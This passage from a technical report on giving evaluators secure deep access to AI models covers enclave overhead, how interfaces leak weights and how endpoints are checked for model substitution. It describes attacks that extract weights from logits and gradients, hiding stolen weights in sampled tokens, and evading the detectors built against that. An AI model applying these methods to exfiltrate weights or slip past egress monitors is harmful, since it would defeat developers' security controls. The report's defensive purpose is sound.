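These percentages compare the same software inside and outside an enclave, so they leave out the larger slowdown from switching to vLLM-Lens. In those timings, ordinary vLLM outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds, vLLM-Lens outside an enclave took 1.567, and vLLM-Lens inside one took 2.168. An evaluator reading activations in an enclave would wait almost five times as long as an ordinary user outside one, and most of that slowdown comes from losing the recordings. The plugin developers' figure of 20% is much lower, perhaps because they generated 1,000 answers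 in large batches. In a large batch, one set of instructions produces many tokens, so sending the instructions takes a smaller share of the time.

A host could reduce the slowdown by turning off the recordings only for the layers the evaluator wants to read. McCann-Sayles and Verma leave this for future work. A prompt search might also slow down less than these figures suggest, because it scores whole prompts in big batches instead of generating one token at a time.

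OpenMined concludes from Pour Demain's research that the obstacle to deep audits is now "institutional design", no longer physics or economics. Alejandro Tlaie, who did that research, now leads OpenMined's audit work, so the conclusion is partly an assessment of his own results. A slowdown of a third is small compared with weeks of negotiating access. But Pour Demain timed the reading of activations on one server, and nobody has published comparable timings for a long optimization run in an enclave that spans several servers.

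In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that enclaves slowed ordinary language-model use by less than 7% on the H100's generation of chips, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for large models and long texts. Tinfoil (2026) looked for public measurements and found only one paper that covered several GPUs of this generation working together, which used emulated drivers.

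On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the throughput lost to enclaves seems to depend on software and configuration. *The Serialized Bridge* reports a loss of 13% to 27%, which software changes reduced to single digits. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss in the low single digits on B200 GPUs, provided the system is "configured correctly".

One such change concerns how vLLM schedules its work. By default, it copies out the results of one step while it prepares the next, which normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step. In an enclave, the copies have to wait for one another, and the same setting adds about 4 milliseconds, according to Phala, a company that sells enclave hosting. Phala also measured a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds for each small transfer between the processor and the GPU, while matrix multiplication inside the GPU ran at 99.8% of normal speed. An enclave would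 therefore slow an optimization program that sends many small values back and forth more than one that keeps its work on the GPU.

Checking attestation reports adds little latency if the evaluator doesn't repeat it for every call. The *OpenPcc* prototype spreads the checking time over many requests, adding a few milliseconds to each. *OpenPcc* also cites a much slower system, based on homomorphic encryption, that produces about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, the 25.6 million tokens in the prompt search would take about four years.

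### Rate limits, shared batches and rounding errors

Hosts often limit how many tokens or requests a user can send per minute. With a limit of a million tokens per minute, the prompt search takes at least 26 minutes, however fast the GPUs are. A request limit can slow the search much more. At 500 requests per minute, it takes more than eight hours if the evaluator sends each candidate separately. If each call can contain all 512 candidates, the request limit adds almost no time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack began with an allowance of 40 million tokens per minute, enough for this search in under a minute.

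Separate requests can also slow down a search step on a busy server, because the step has to wait for its slowest request. If 1% of requests take 30 seconds and the rest are almost instant, the average delay is only 0.3 seconds. But if a step sends 512 requests, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4%, so nearly every step takes 30 seconds.

Sharing a server can also slightly change a model's outputs. Computers round during a calculation, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 gives 101. A GPU may split up its sums differently when a batch grows, so other users' requests can change the last digits of an evaluator's scores. In a mixture-of-experts model, this difference can occasionally send a token to a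 different expert and change the output more noticeably.

These errors rarely matter when one answer is clearly better than another, but a search often has to choose between nearly equal candidates. Suppose all 512 candidates are equally good and rounding changes each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. The top candidate will then score about 0.003 above the average, and the search will select it as an improvement. Over hundreds of steps, the search may keep switching between prompts that are no better than the ones it started with.

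One remedy is to score the ten best candidates again, along with the current prompt, and switch only if one of them still scores clearly better. Scoring these 11 prompts four more times adds 44 runs to the original 512, about 9% more computing. On a remote model it also adds another call to each step, so with 30 seconds of queueing per call the search would take four hours longer. The evaluator could save most of that time by checking only every tenth step.

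Rounding is a bigger problem for an evaluator who has to estimate gradients. If a host allows steering but doesn't return gradients, the evaluator can add a small amount *h* to one activation, measure how much the score changes and divide by *h*. For a single token in a layer with 8,192 activations, this takes 8,193 runs, including one unmodified run for comparison, while one backward pass gives the whole gradient. Dividing by *h* also magnifies errors in the score. If the score fluctuates by 0.001 and *h* is 0.01, the estimate can be off by about 0.1. A larger *h* reduces this error but measures the effect of a small change less accurately.

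### Hosted training or rented GPUs

For a model with public weights, the evaluator can either pay a host for training or rent GPUs. The better choice depends mostly on how busy the rented GPUs would be. Suppose a GPU costs *g* dollars per hour to rent, and a host charges *h* dollars for an hour of actual computing on the same GPU. If the rented GPU is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, each useful hour costs *g*/*u*, so renting is cheaper when *u* is greater than *g*/*h*. For example, if the host charges twice the rental price, renting is cheaper only if the GPUs are busy more than half the time.

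That is difficult for small elicitation jobs. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model on 16 worked solutions of 500 tokens each, for ten passes. Training an adapter takes about four operations per parameter for each token, so the job takes 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 56 seconds on one GPU. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the computation costs about five cents. Renting eight GPUs for an hour would cost $24, and they would be idle for most of it. A host with many users can spread the cost of idle time among them and make a profit by charging only several times the five cents.

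Reinforcement learning takes much more computing. With 200 steps, 64 questions per step, 16 answers per question and 2,000 tokens per answer, the model writes and trains on about 410 million tokens. This takes about 120 GPU-hours, or $360 at the same assumed price. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because GPUs are less efficient when a model writes one token at a time. Eight GPUs would be busy for at least 15 hours, so an evaluator with the skills to run them might well save money by renting them.

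For the largest open models, using a host stays cheaper than running your own GPUs up to a higher level of use. Towards AI's *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* points out that even a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, needs eight H200-class GPUs, and that most companies can't keep such a cluster busy all day. The article is about using the model, but idle GPUs cost the same if the cluster is for training. Training also needs memory for gradients and stored activations, so the smallest workable cluster may be larger.

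When an evaluator has exclusive use of the GPUs, as in an enclave set up for one test, idle time also costs money. At the assumed price, the prompt search uses about $7.50 of computing. If the evaluator's program pauses the search for 30 seconds at every call, for example while a person or slow program checks the result, the eight GPUs sit idle for more than eight hours and the bill rises to about $208.

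With a closed model, the evaluator can't compare offers because only the developer or its partners can sell access. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, which would rent 33 GPUs at $3 an hour each. OpenAI had not said how many GPUs a job used, so it is unclear how much of that price paid for hardware.

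## How much of the weights an interface can leak

A user can learn something about the model from everything an interface returns. A developer with a closed model has to consider four kinds of loss separately, because a defence against one may not prevent another.

The most serious leak is a copy of the weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert describe one such leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Keeping the weights with the host prevents this kind of leak because researchers are never given a copy.

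A thief who cannot copy the weights file may still be able to reconstruct some of the weights from the values an interface returns. Another method, called imitation or distillation, is to train a new model on the outputs. The new model has different weights but may be nearly as useful. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying.

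Finally, an outsider may learn trade secrets, such as the number of layers or how the developer trained the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or the serving code can be highly sensitive.

### Reading both sides of a layer

Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying a list of activations by a table of weights:

*y* = *Wx*

Here *x* is the input list, *W* is the table and *y* is the output list. If *x* contains *n* numbers, anyone who sees the results for *n* independent inputs can work out the whole table. Inputs are independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

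The final table of the toy transformer has two columns, so two inputs are enough. Suppose one prompt produces the activations (1, 2) and the logits 2, 1 and 4, and another produces (3, 1) and the logits 6, 3 and 2. If the weights for "Paris" are *a* and *b*, then

*a* + 2*b* = 2 and 3*a* + *b* = 6,

which gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. The same method gives the rows for "Rome" and "Sorry". For a table with 8,192 columns, the inputs could come from a text of about 6,000 words.

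Someone who sees only the table's inputs or only its outputs learns much less. The logits 2, 1 and 4 could come from the activations (1, 2) and the original table, or from the activations (2, 2) and a table whose first column is half as large. Both versions behave identically, as do infinitely many others. An evaluator who reads activations at a single point between two layers faces the same ambiguity.

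This gives a host a fairly easy way to reduce the risk. Training a probe or steering a model usually requires access at only one point, so the host could allow that and refuse requests for both the input and output of the same table. NNsight has no such restriction and lets researchers read almost anything. vLLM-Lens returns only the residual stream, but reading it before and after a layer still gives the whole layer's input and output. These equations can't recover the layer's weights, because a layer includes attention and other steps that aren't simple multiplications. With enough examples, though, a thief could try to train a substitute for the layer.

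Reconstructing weights from outputs requires at least as large a download as copying the weights directly. For a square table, the outputs needed contain as many numbers as the table itself. But these outputs look like ordinary research data, so a rule against downloading weights wouldn't catch them.

### What logits reveal

In the toy transformer, the logit for "Paris" is twice the logit for "Rome" on every prompt. Someone who collected logits from enough prompts would notice that the three logits vary in only two independent ways, and could infer that the last layer's lists have two entries.

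The same thing happens in real models because the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width (the number of activations per token). A model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 produces 32,000 logits at a time, but they vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on open models with known widths. For Pythia 1.4B, the number of independent directions grew with each new prompt until it reached the model's width of 2,048, then stopped. The estimates were off by at most one for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

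Full logits also reveal the final weight table, apart from the kind of ambiguity described above. Carlini and colleagues proved that logits alone can't fully resolve this ambiguity for a transformer with residual connections, but the tables they recovered nearly matched the real ones after they accounted for it.

Commercial interfaces at the time did not return all the logits. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Together, these features let the researchers assemble the full set over many queries. They attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

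| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final table |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers did not extract the tables for which they had only estimated the cost of extraction, and they deleted the data from the attacks.

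The final table holds a small share of a large model's weights, such as 0.4% (about 262 million) in LLaMA 65B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of extracting this one. Their result mattered because it was the first precise extraction of weights from a language model in commercial use.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the researchers had suggested refusing requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. If the companies had hidden only the log-probabilities, an attacker could still have used the bias option to recover each logit from the tokens the model chose, with about 15 times as many queries.

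Such changes can take useful tools away from evaluators. OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt in 2023. Before that, an evaluator could put a candidate answer in the prompt and read off the probability the model assigned to it. Removing the bias option also prevents some legitimate uses, such as forcing answers into a fixed format or imitating the effects of fine-tuning.

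A host could often avoid this conflict by returning scores only for a fixed list of tokens. The logits for the letters A, B, C and D can vary in at most four independent ways, so they can't reveal a width of 8,192, however many questions the evaluator asks. This works only if users can't change the list to collect other logits. It also doesn't hide the width from an evaluator who can read activations, because the number of values in a single activation vector gives the width.

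### What gradients and adapters add

In the toy transformer, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Sorry" had a gradient of (2, −2) with respect to the activations. This is the "Paris" row of the weight table, (2, 0), minus the "Sorry" row, (0, 2). The gradient of the "Paris" logit alone would be the "Paris" row, so a single gradient can reveal weights that would otherwise take several input-output pairs to work out.

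This relationship is less direct in real models, which usually rescale the activations before the final table. A gradient taken further back also combines weights from every layer between that point and the output. An input gradient for a prompt search passes through the whole model, so recovering individual weights from it would be much harder.

Gradients with respect to the weights reveal activations instead. For the "Paris" row, this gradient was (1, 2), which is the list of activations. A training interface that returned such gradients would therefore reveal activations even if it had no command for reading them.

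Carlini and colleagues recount earlier attacks that copied small neural networks. In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed that an attacker who could compute gradients could copy a simple two-layer network almost bit for bit. Later attacks needed only outputs and worked on deeper networks, but none of these methods scales to commercial language models, which are far larger and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle. Language models also accept tokens instead of arbitrary numbers, which makes it impractical to estimate gradients from tiny changes to the input. An evaluator who can write activations can make such tiny changes, so deep access would remove this last obstacle.

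A downloadable adapter contains the trained change *BA*, not the original weights *W*. But training calculates this change from activations and gradients, so the adapter carries traces of both. An adapter saved after one step on a single example would roughly record the activations and gradients for that example. After thousands of examples, the traces would be mixed together and presumably much harder to interpret. A host therefore reveals more if it lets users choose every batch and download the adapter after each step than if it returns only the finished adapter.

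Most evaluators would lose little if a closed model's adapter stayed on the host's machines, because they can't run it elsewhere. But they couldn't study how training had changed the weights unless the host ran that analysis for them.

### Defences and what they cost researchers

Rounding makes each returned value less precise. A probe can usually tolerate the small errors this introduces, but they could ruin a prompt search that has to choose between candidates whose scores differ by 0.001. Rounding also makes it harder for a program to hide weights in the last digits of its results, where an output reviewer would be unlikely to spot them.

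Adding random noise has a similar effect, but a thief can cut the noise to a tenth by repeating a query 100 times and averaging the answers. The host can prevent this by adding the same noise every time a prompt is repeated, although a thief could still gather information from many different prompts. Carlini and colleagues think enough noise would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. They also suggest hiding the model's true width by adding fake dimensions to the final layer that barely affect the answers. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. This could also mislead an honest researcher studying the model's architecture.

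Returning only summaries gives much stronger protection. A probe's accuracy, rounded to two decimal places, can take 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries less than seven bits of information. A thousand such results contain less than a kilobyte. As in an enclave, researchers have less room for exploratory work.

A query budget limits how often the evaluator can use the model. The budget would have to be below 8,192 sets of logits to hide a width of 8,192 from someone who sees full logits. Sampling 20 answers to each of 500 questions takes 10,000 runs, and the prompt search in the previous section takes 256,000, so a budget that small would rule out much of the research that deep access is for. The host also can't base the limit on the real width, because an attacker could then work out the width from the limit.

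Another problem with budgets, which Carlini and colleagues raise, is that an attacker can open many accounts. A commercial provider would therefore have to track queries across all its customers, which would reduce their privacy somewhat. Tracking should be easier with a small group of vetted evaluators, whose identities the host already knows.

Staff can also review results before release, as they do in a secure room, but this is slow and works poorly for large arrays of numbers. Software that looks for suspicious queries would be quicker, but attackers have often defeated such detectors.

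### A cap of one gigabyte a day

A cap on outgoing data (sometimes called an egress budget), like the one Bau proposes for closed models, protects the complete weights better than it protects anything else. If a model takes up 1 terabyte and the host lets out 1 gigabyte a day, copying the whole model takes 1,000 days. An evaluator with 20 days of access could take at most 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the model.

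These figures assume that all users share one cap. If each user has a separate allowance, ten people working together could extract the weights in 100 days. Compression also speeds up theft, so a terabyte of weights compressed to a quarter of its size would take 250 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) nevertheless describes strict upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences. It also suggests making the weights harder to compress and marking them so that investigators can trace a stolen copy.

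The cap looks less reassuring when compared with the size of the exports researchers may want. The sizes below, except in the last row, are for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number.

| What leaves the host | Approximate size | Share of a 1 GB daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 probe accuracies | Under 1 kilobyte | Almost none |
| A million tokens of text | 4 megabytes | 0.4% |
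| One layer's activations for the last token of 2,000 texts | 33 megabytes | 3% |
| Gradients from a 500-step prompt search | 0.8 gigabytes | 80% |
| The weights of one layer | 1.7 gigabytes | Nearly 2 days |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 16.4 gigabytes | More than 16 days |
| The weights of a 1-terabyte model | 1,000 gigabytes | 1,000 days |

The activations for a million tokens take up almost ten times as much space as the weights of the layer that produced them. If the host raises the download cap so that a researcher can get those activations in a day, a thief could copy the model's terabyte of weights in about two months.

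Even the low cap does little to prevent imitation. It allows about 250 million tokens a day, enough for a very large set of training examples. A privileged evaluator may also see the raw chain of thought, which could be more useful for training an imitation than the summaries ordinary customers get. Only a limit on queries, or a contract that forbids training on the answers, addresses this risk directly.

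A thief who has broken into the server could also hide the weights inside ordinary answers by choosing tokens in a pattern that encodes them, instead of sampling at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence that fixes the random numbers in advance. A separate server then checks whether those numbers could have produced each token. Small rounding differences still leave an attacker some freedom, but in a test with an open 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. By the paper's calculation, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a busy server would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

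*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) develops a version of the detection test that can check for theft after every answer without false alarms building up. It quickly detected attackers who didn't know the random numbers. Some who knew them escaped detection for at least 250 answers while sending a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000.

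These checks wouldn't stop an evaluator whose own program hides weights in its results. Rerunning the program on a second server would produce the same results, including the hidden weights.

### What a formal bound can guarantee

Tlaie and colleagues designed an enclave in which an egress pipeline controls everything that leaves. In their 2026 conference paper, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, they claim that the pipeline "bounds extraction risk" and present a formal threat model of what an attacker could know and do. A bound would help a developer more than a general promise of security because the developer could compare it with the size of the model.

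The simplest bound of this kind comes from counting. A message of *b* bits can take at most 2ᵇ forms, so it can't distinguish between more than 2ᵇ possible sets of weights. If *R* stands for everything an evaluator receives, the information it contains about the weights is

*I*(*W*; *R*) ≤ *b*.

With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day over 20 days, *b* is 160 billion bits, compared with 8 trillion bits for a 1-terabyte model. This holds whatever program the evaluator runs, but only under several assumptions.

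The host has to count every way information can leave. On NDIF, these include saved results, printed messages and timing, since a program could run longer when a weight is positive than when it is negative. Sharing hardware creates similar risks. Carlini and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

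The host also has to add up what different evaluators receive, in case they work together. The bound limits only what they learn through the interface, so it protects less if they already know much of the model. Suppose a company builds a product by replacing the final layer of an open model. An outsider can run the open layers to get the activations that feed into the new layer, then work out that layer from the product's outputs. Researchers carried out a similar attack in 2021.

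Even when these assumptions hold, the bound limits only the amount of data that can leak, regardless of its value. Twenty gigabytes is a small part of a terabyte, but it could contain several complete layers or the full details of an unpublished training method. The bound also holds only if the software enforces the cap correctly.

### The RUSI taskforce's risk matrix

Model theft is only one of the risks in the RUSI report. Hurel and colleagues based the report on consultations and three online workshops held from October to December 2025. These involved 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Google, which supported the project, has an interest in the subject because it would have to grant outsiders access to its own closed models. The report states that it may not reflect Google's views.

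The report names seven categories of security risk. Model theft covers both copying and distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. Model manipulation changes the model, for example by inserting a hidden trigger, while a jailbreak gets around its safeguards without changing it. Accidental exposure involves no attacker. The remaining two are stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

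The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means no rating was given.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Stolen credentials | Continued access |
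|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
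| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to change. The main problem for designs that keep weights with the host is that "reading internals" covers both activations and weights. Access to one layer's activations therefore gets the same "high" rating for theft as permission to download the whole model. The row for changing internals likewise combines lasting edits to the weights with temporary steering. A developer could use the matrix to check for overlooked risks, but would need a more detailed version to choose between NNsight, vLLM-Lens and an endpoint that returns only scores.

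The recommended controls combine technology, procedures and contracts. Controls against theft include enclaves, environments that block exports, logs of each session, staff screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Controls against reconstruction include interfaces limited to the agreed test, reviews of query patterns and a ban on collecting outputs for distillation. Hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically address the last two categories. The report makes developers responsible for the technical controls and both sides responsible for most of the rest.

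The RUSI report gives no figures for data caps or query budgets, so each developer would still have to work out its own. But the first key recommendation RUSI lists for the report is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, so a developer can't cite the "high" ratings as RUSI's support for refusing all access.

### Are evaluators riskier than employees?

Evaluators can reply that developers already trust many employees with the same secrets. In one of the report's examples, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI supercomputing systems. An outsider using an interface with a data cap may well be less able to steal a model than an employee who can open the weight files.

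Suppose 300 employees can already reach a model's internals, and the developer gives six evaluators the same access. If everyone with access is equally likely to steal, the expected number of insider thefts rises by 2%. If each evaluator is five times as likely to steal as an employee, it rises by 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the increase depends on how many employees already have that particular access, not on the size of the company. If only ten people can reach the weights, adding six more raises the expected number of thefts by 60%, assuming all are equally likely to steal.

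Outside evaluators can also add risks that employees don't. They may work with several competing developers and could unintentionally carry ideas between them. If they connect remotely, the developer has to rely on the security of their computers, and METR's stolen key shows that even an experienced evaluator can lose a credential. Working on company devices, as METR's team does at Anthropic, removes much of this security risk.

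So far, few outsiders have had enough access to be compared directly with employees. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. The reply is strongest for a small, screened team that works on site or sends programs to an interface that tightly limits what it returns. It is weaker for a remote service that returns unlimited activations, because a stolen account could give a stranger much of what an employee can see.

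## Checking which model answered and repeating the result

An evaluator who never holds the weights has to trust the host about which model produced the answers. The host might run a different checkpoint from the one it named. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a motive to do this, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. The host might also save money by running a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16.

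A hidden system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's owner blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A host can also update a model without telling anyone, or recognise an evaluator's account or test questions and send only those queries to the genuine model.

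The best-documented cases of suspected model substitution involve resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of models like GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The identity check is probabilistic, so failing it is evidence of substitution but not proof. The study provides no evidence that developers swap models during safety evaluations, but an evaluator who sees only answers would have the same trouble noticing a swap.

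### A test with two endpoints

Suppose an evaluator has a trusted copy of a model and wants to know whether a remote endpoint runs the same model. The null hypothesis is that both have the same probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. The evaluator sends one prompt to each ten times, with the same sampling settings. The trusted copy answers "Paris" seven times and "Sorry" three times, while the endpoint answers "Paris" once and "Sorry" nine times.

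If the null hypothesis is true, the endpoint an answer came from makes no difference. The evaluator can therefore repeatedly shuffle the 20 answers, divide them into two groups of ten and count how often the "Paris" answers split seven to one or more unevenly. This happens in about 2% of shuffles, which is below the usual 5% cutoff, so the evaluator would reject the null hypothesis.

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so the test needs a measure of similarity. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers match, then calculate

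distance = similarity within sample 1 + similarity within sample 2 − 2 × similarity between the samples.

In the example, two answers from the trusted copy match 53% of the time, two from the endpoint match 80% of the time, and an answer from the copy matches one from the endpoint 34% of the time. The distance is 0.53 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65. For identical models, it would be close to zero on average.

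In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test typically caught an altered model in about three out of four attempts (a median power of 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. One host's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that no host saw the results before publication.

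### Why honest hosts can fail

Even an honest host cannot satisfy the null hypothesis, because rounding varies with hardware, software and batch size. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had models always choose the most likely token, which should remove all randomness. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial hosts still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines.

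The evaluator therefore has to allow for harmless differences, which weakens the test. If two machines running the same model often produce distances of up to 0.3, the threshold has to be at least 0.3, and a substitute model with a distance of 0.2 will pass. Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allowed for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, default prompts and penalties for repeated words. Its test scores how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer. It corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, such as a different temperature, then counts the answers that are still extreme. In one setting, an endpoint failed if more than seven of 200 answers were extreme. If the host had used a substitute model for 10% of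 the answers, about 20 would come from the substitute, and the endpoint would probably pass if only five of those were extreme.

When Mei and colleagues left the penalties out of the allowed configurations, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. When they included the penalties, no ordinary endpoint failed more than 7% of the time. The hardest substitute to detect was the claimed model's previous release. In one setting, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. An evaluator who suspects a developer of swapping checkpoints would face the same difficulty, since two checkpoints of one model may be even more alike than two releases.

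Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one answer from the endpoint for each prompt and rank it among 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the endpoint runs that same model, every rank is equally likely. A dishonest host might notice repeated prompts, but this test doesn't need them. However, the researchers did not try it against a host that knew the method.

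*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that about 72 queries can reveal that a 4-bit version of the model is producing 10% of the answers, but only if the prompts allow many different answers. The experiment used a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Study | Test | Queries to the endpoint | What it detected | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Distance between two sets of answers | 250 | Most 4-bit and 8-bit versions, watermarks, fine-tuning | Many 16-bit versions of 32-bit models |
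| Cai and colleagues | The same distance test, with the host mixing models | 25 prompts, repeated | Some 8-bit versions of large models | An 8-bit version behind 20% of answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rank among 100 trusted answers | 100 | Hidden jailbreak prompts, some 4-bit versions | Most 8-bit versions |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Average log-probabilities | 10 per sample | Changes as small as one step of fine-tuning | Some small LoRA updates |
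| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | Telltale differences in the text | About 72 | A 4-bit version behind 10% of answers | The same version on prompts with predictable answers |
| Mei and colleagues | Count of extreme answers | 200 | 10% substitution, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | A previous release; 4-bit versions on short answers |

### Log-probabilities and closed models

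Log-probabilities reveal small changes much faster than text does. Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" averages −2.17 one week and −2.25 the next, with random variation of about 0.01. Ten readings from each week would make the change obvious. In the text, "Paris" would fall from 11.4% of answers to 10.5%, and the evaluator would need nearly 10,000 answers from each week to be reasonably sure of the difference.

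Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities the host returns. They then compare the averages from two periods with a shuffle test like the one above. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. They monitored 189 endpoints from ten hosts for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 endpoints at Fireworks. But the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that uses the first token of each answer, so it works with hosts that return only text.

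These methods suit closed models because they compare an endpoint with its own past and don't require a trusted copy. *KBF* (2026) also works without the weights, by comparing a reseller with the developer's official API. It detected all 155 substitutions that would save a reseller money and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. But when the developer is the suspected host, its official API isn't an independent reference.

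Full logits can help identify what kind of change a host has made. In the toy transformer, a hidden system prompt would change the activations and therefore the logits, but the logit for "Paris" would still be twice the logit for "Rome". After the training step in the first section, the two logits were 3.25 and 1, so this was no longer true. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) uses this idea to distinguish, in real models, a changed prompt or partial fine-tuning from a LoRA update and from full fine-tuning. Researchers can't run this check if the host withholds logits to protect its final weight table.

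The host can identify an evaluator on a privileged endpoint by the access key. Ordinary-looking prompts could help an anonymous customer avoid special treatment, but they don't hide this evaluator's identity.

### Hashes and recomputed answers

A host can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights before the evaluation. If there is a dispute, an inspector can hash the stored file and compare the result with the published hash. The commitment should also cover the system prompt, the sampling settings and the filters, since the host could change any of these without changing the weights. If the system prompt is short, the host needs to add a long random string to it before hashing. Otherwise, outsiders could guess the prompt and check their guesses against the hash.

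A hash identifies the file the host promised to use, but not the file that produced an answer. Attestation from an enclave can establish which file produced it. Cryptographic proofs can too, but in a 2022 study that Gao and colleagues cite, proving one prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes. Cai and colleagues suggest simpler commitments as part of a future standard for verifiable answers, but do not test any.

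Another option is for a trusted party with the weights to recompute some of the answers. The host would first hand over a signed record of every prompt and answer, and the checker would then choose some at random. If the host used the wrong model for a fraction *f* of the answers and the checker recomputes *k* of them, the chance of including at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If the host substitutes another model for 10% of answers, checking 44 answers gives a 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. If it substitutes 1%, the checker needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the checker can recognise every substitution, but rounding differences make this difficult. One solution is to fix the random numbers used for sampling in advance, as in the defence against hidden weights in the previous section. Mei and colleagues also mention three methods,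 SVIP, TOPLOC and DiFR, that can verify answers despite rounding differences if the host cooperates.

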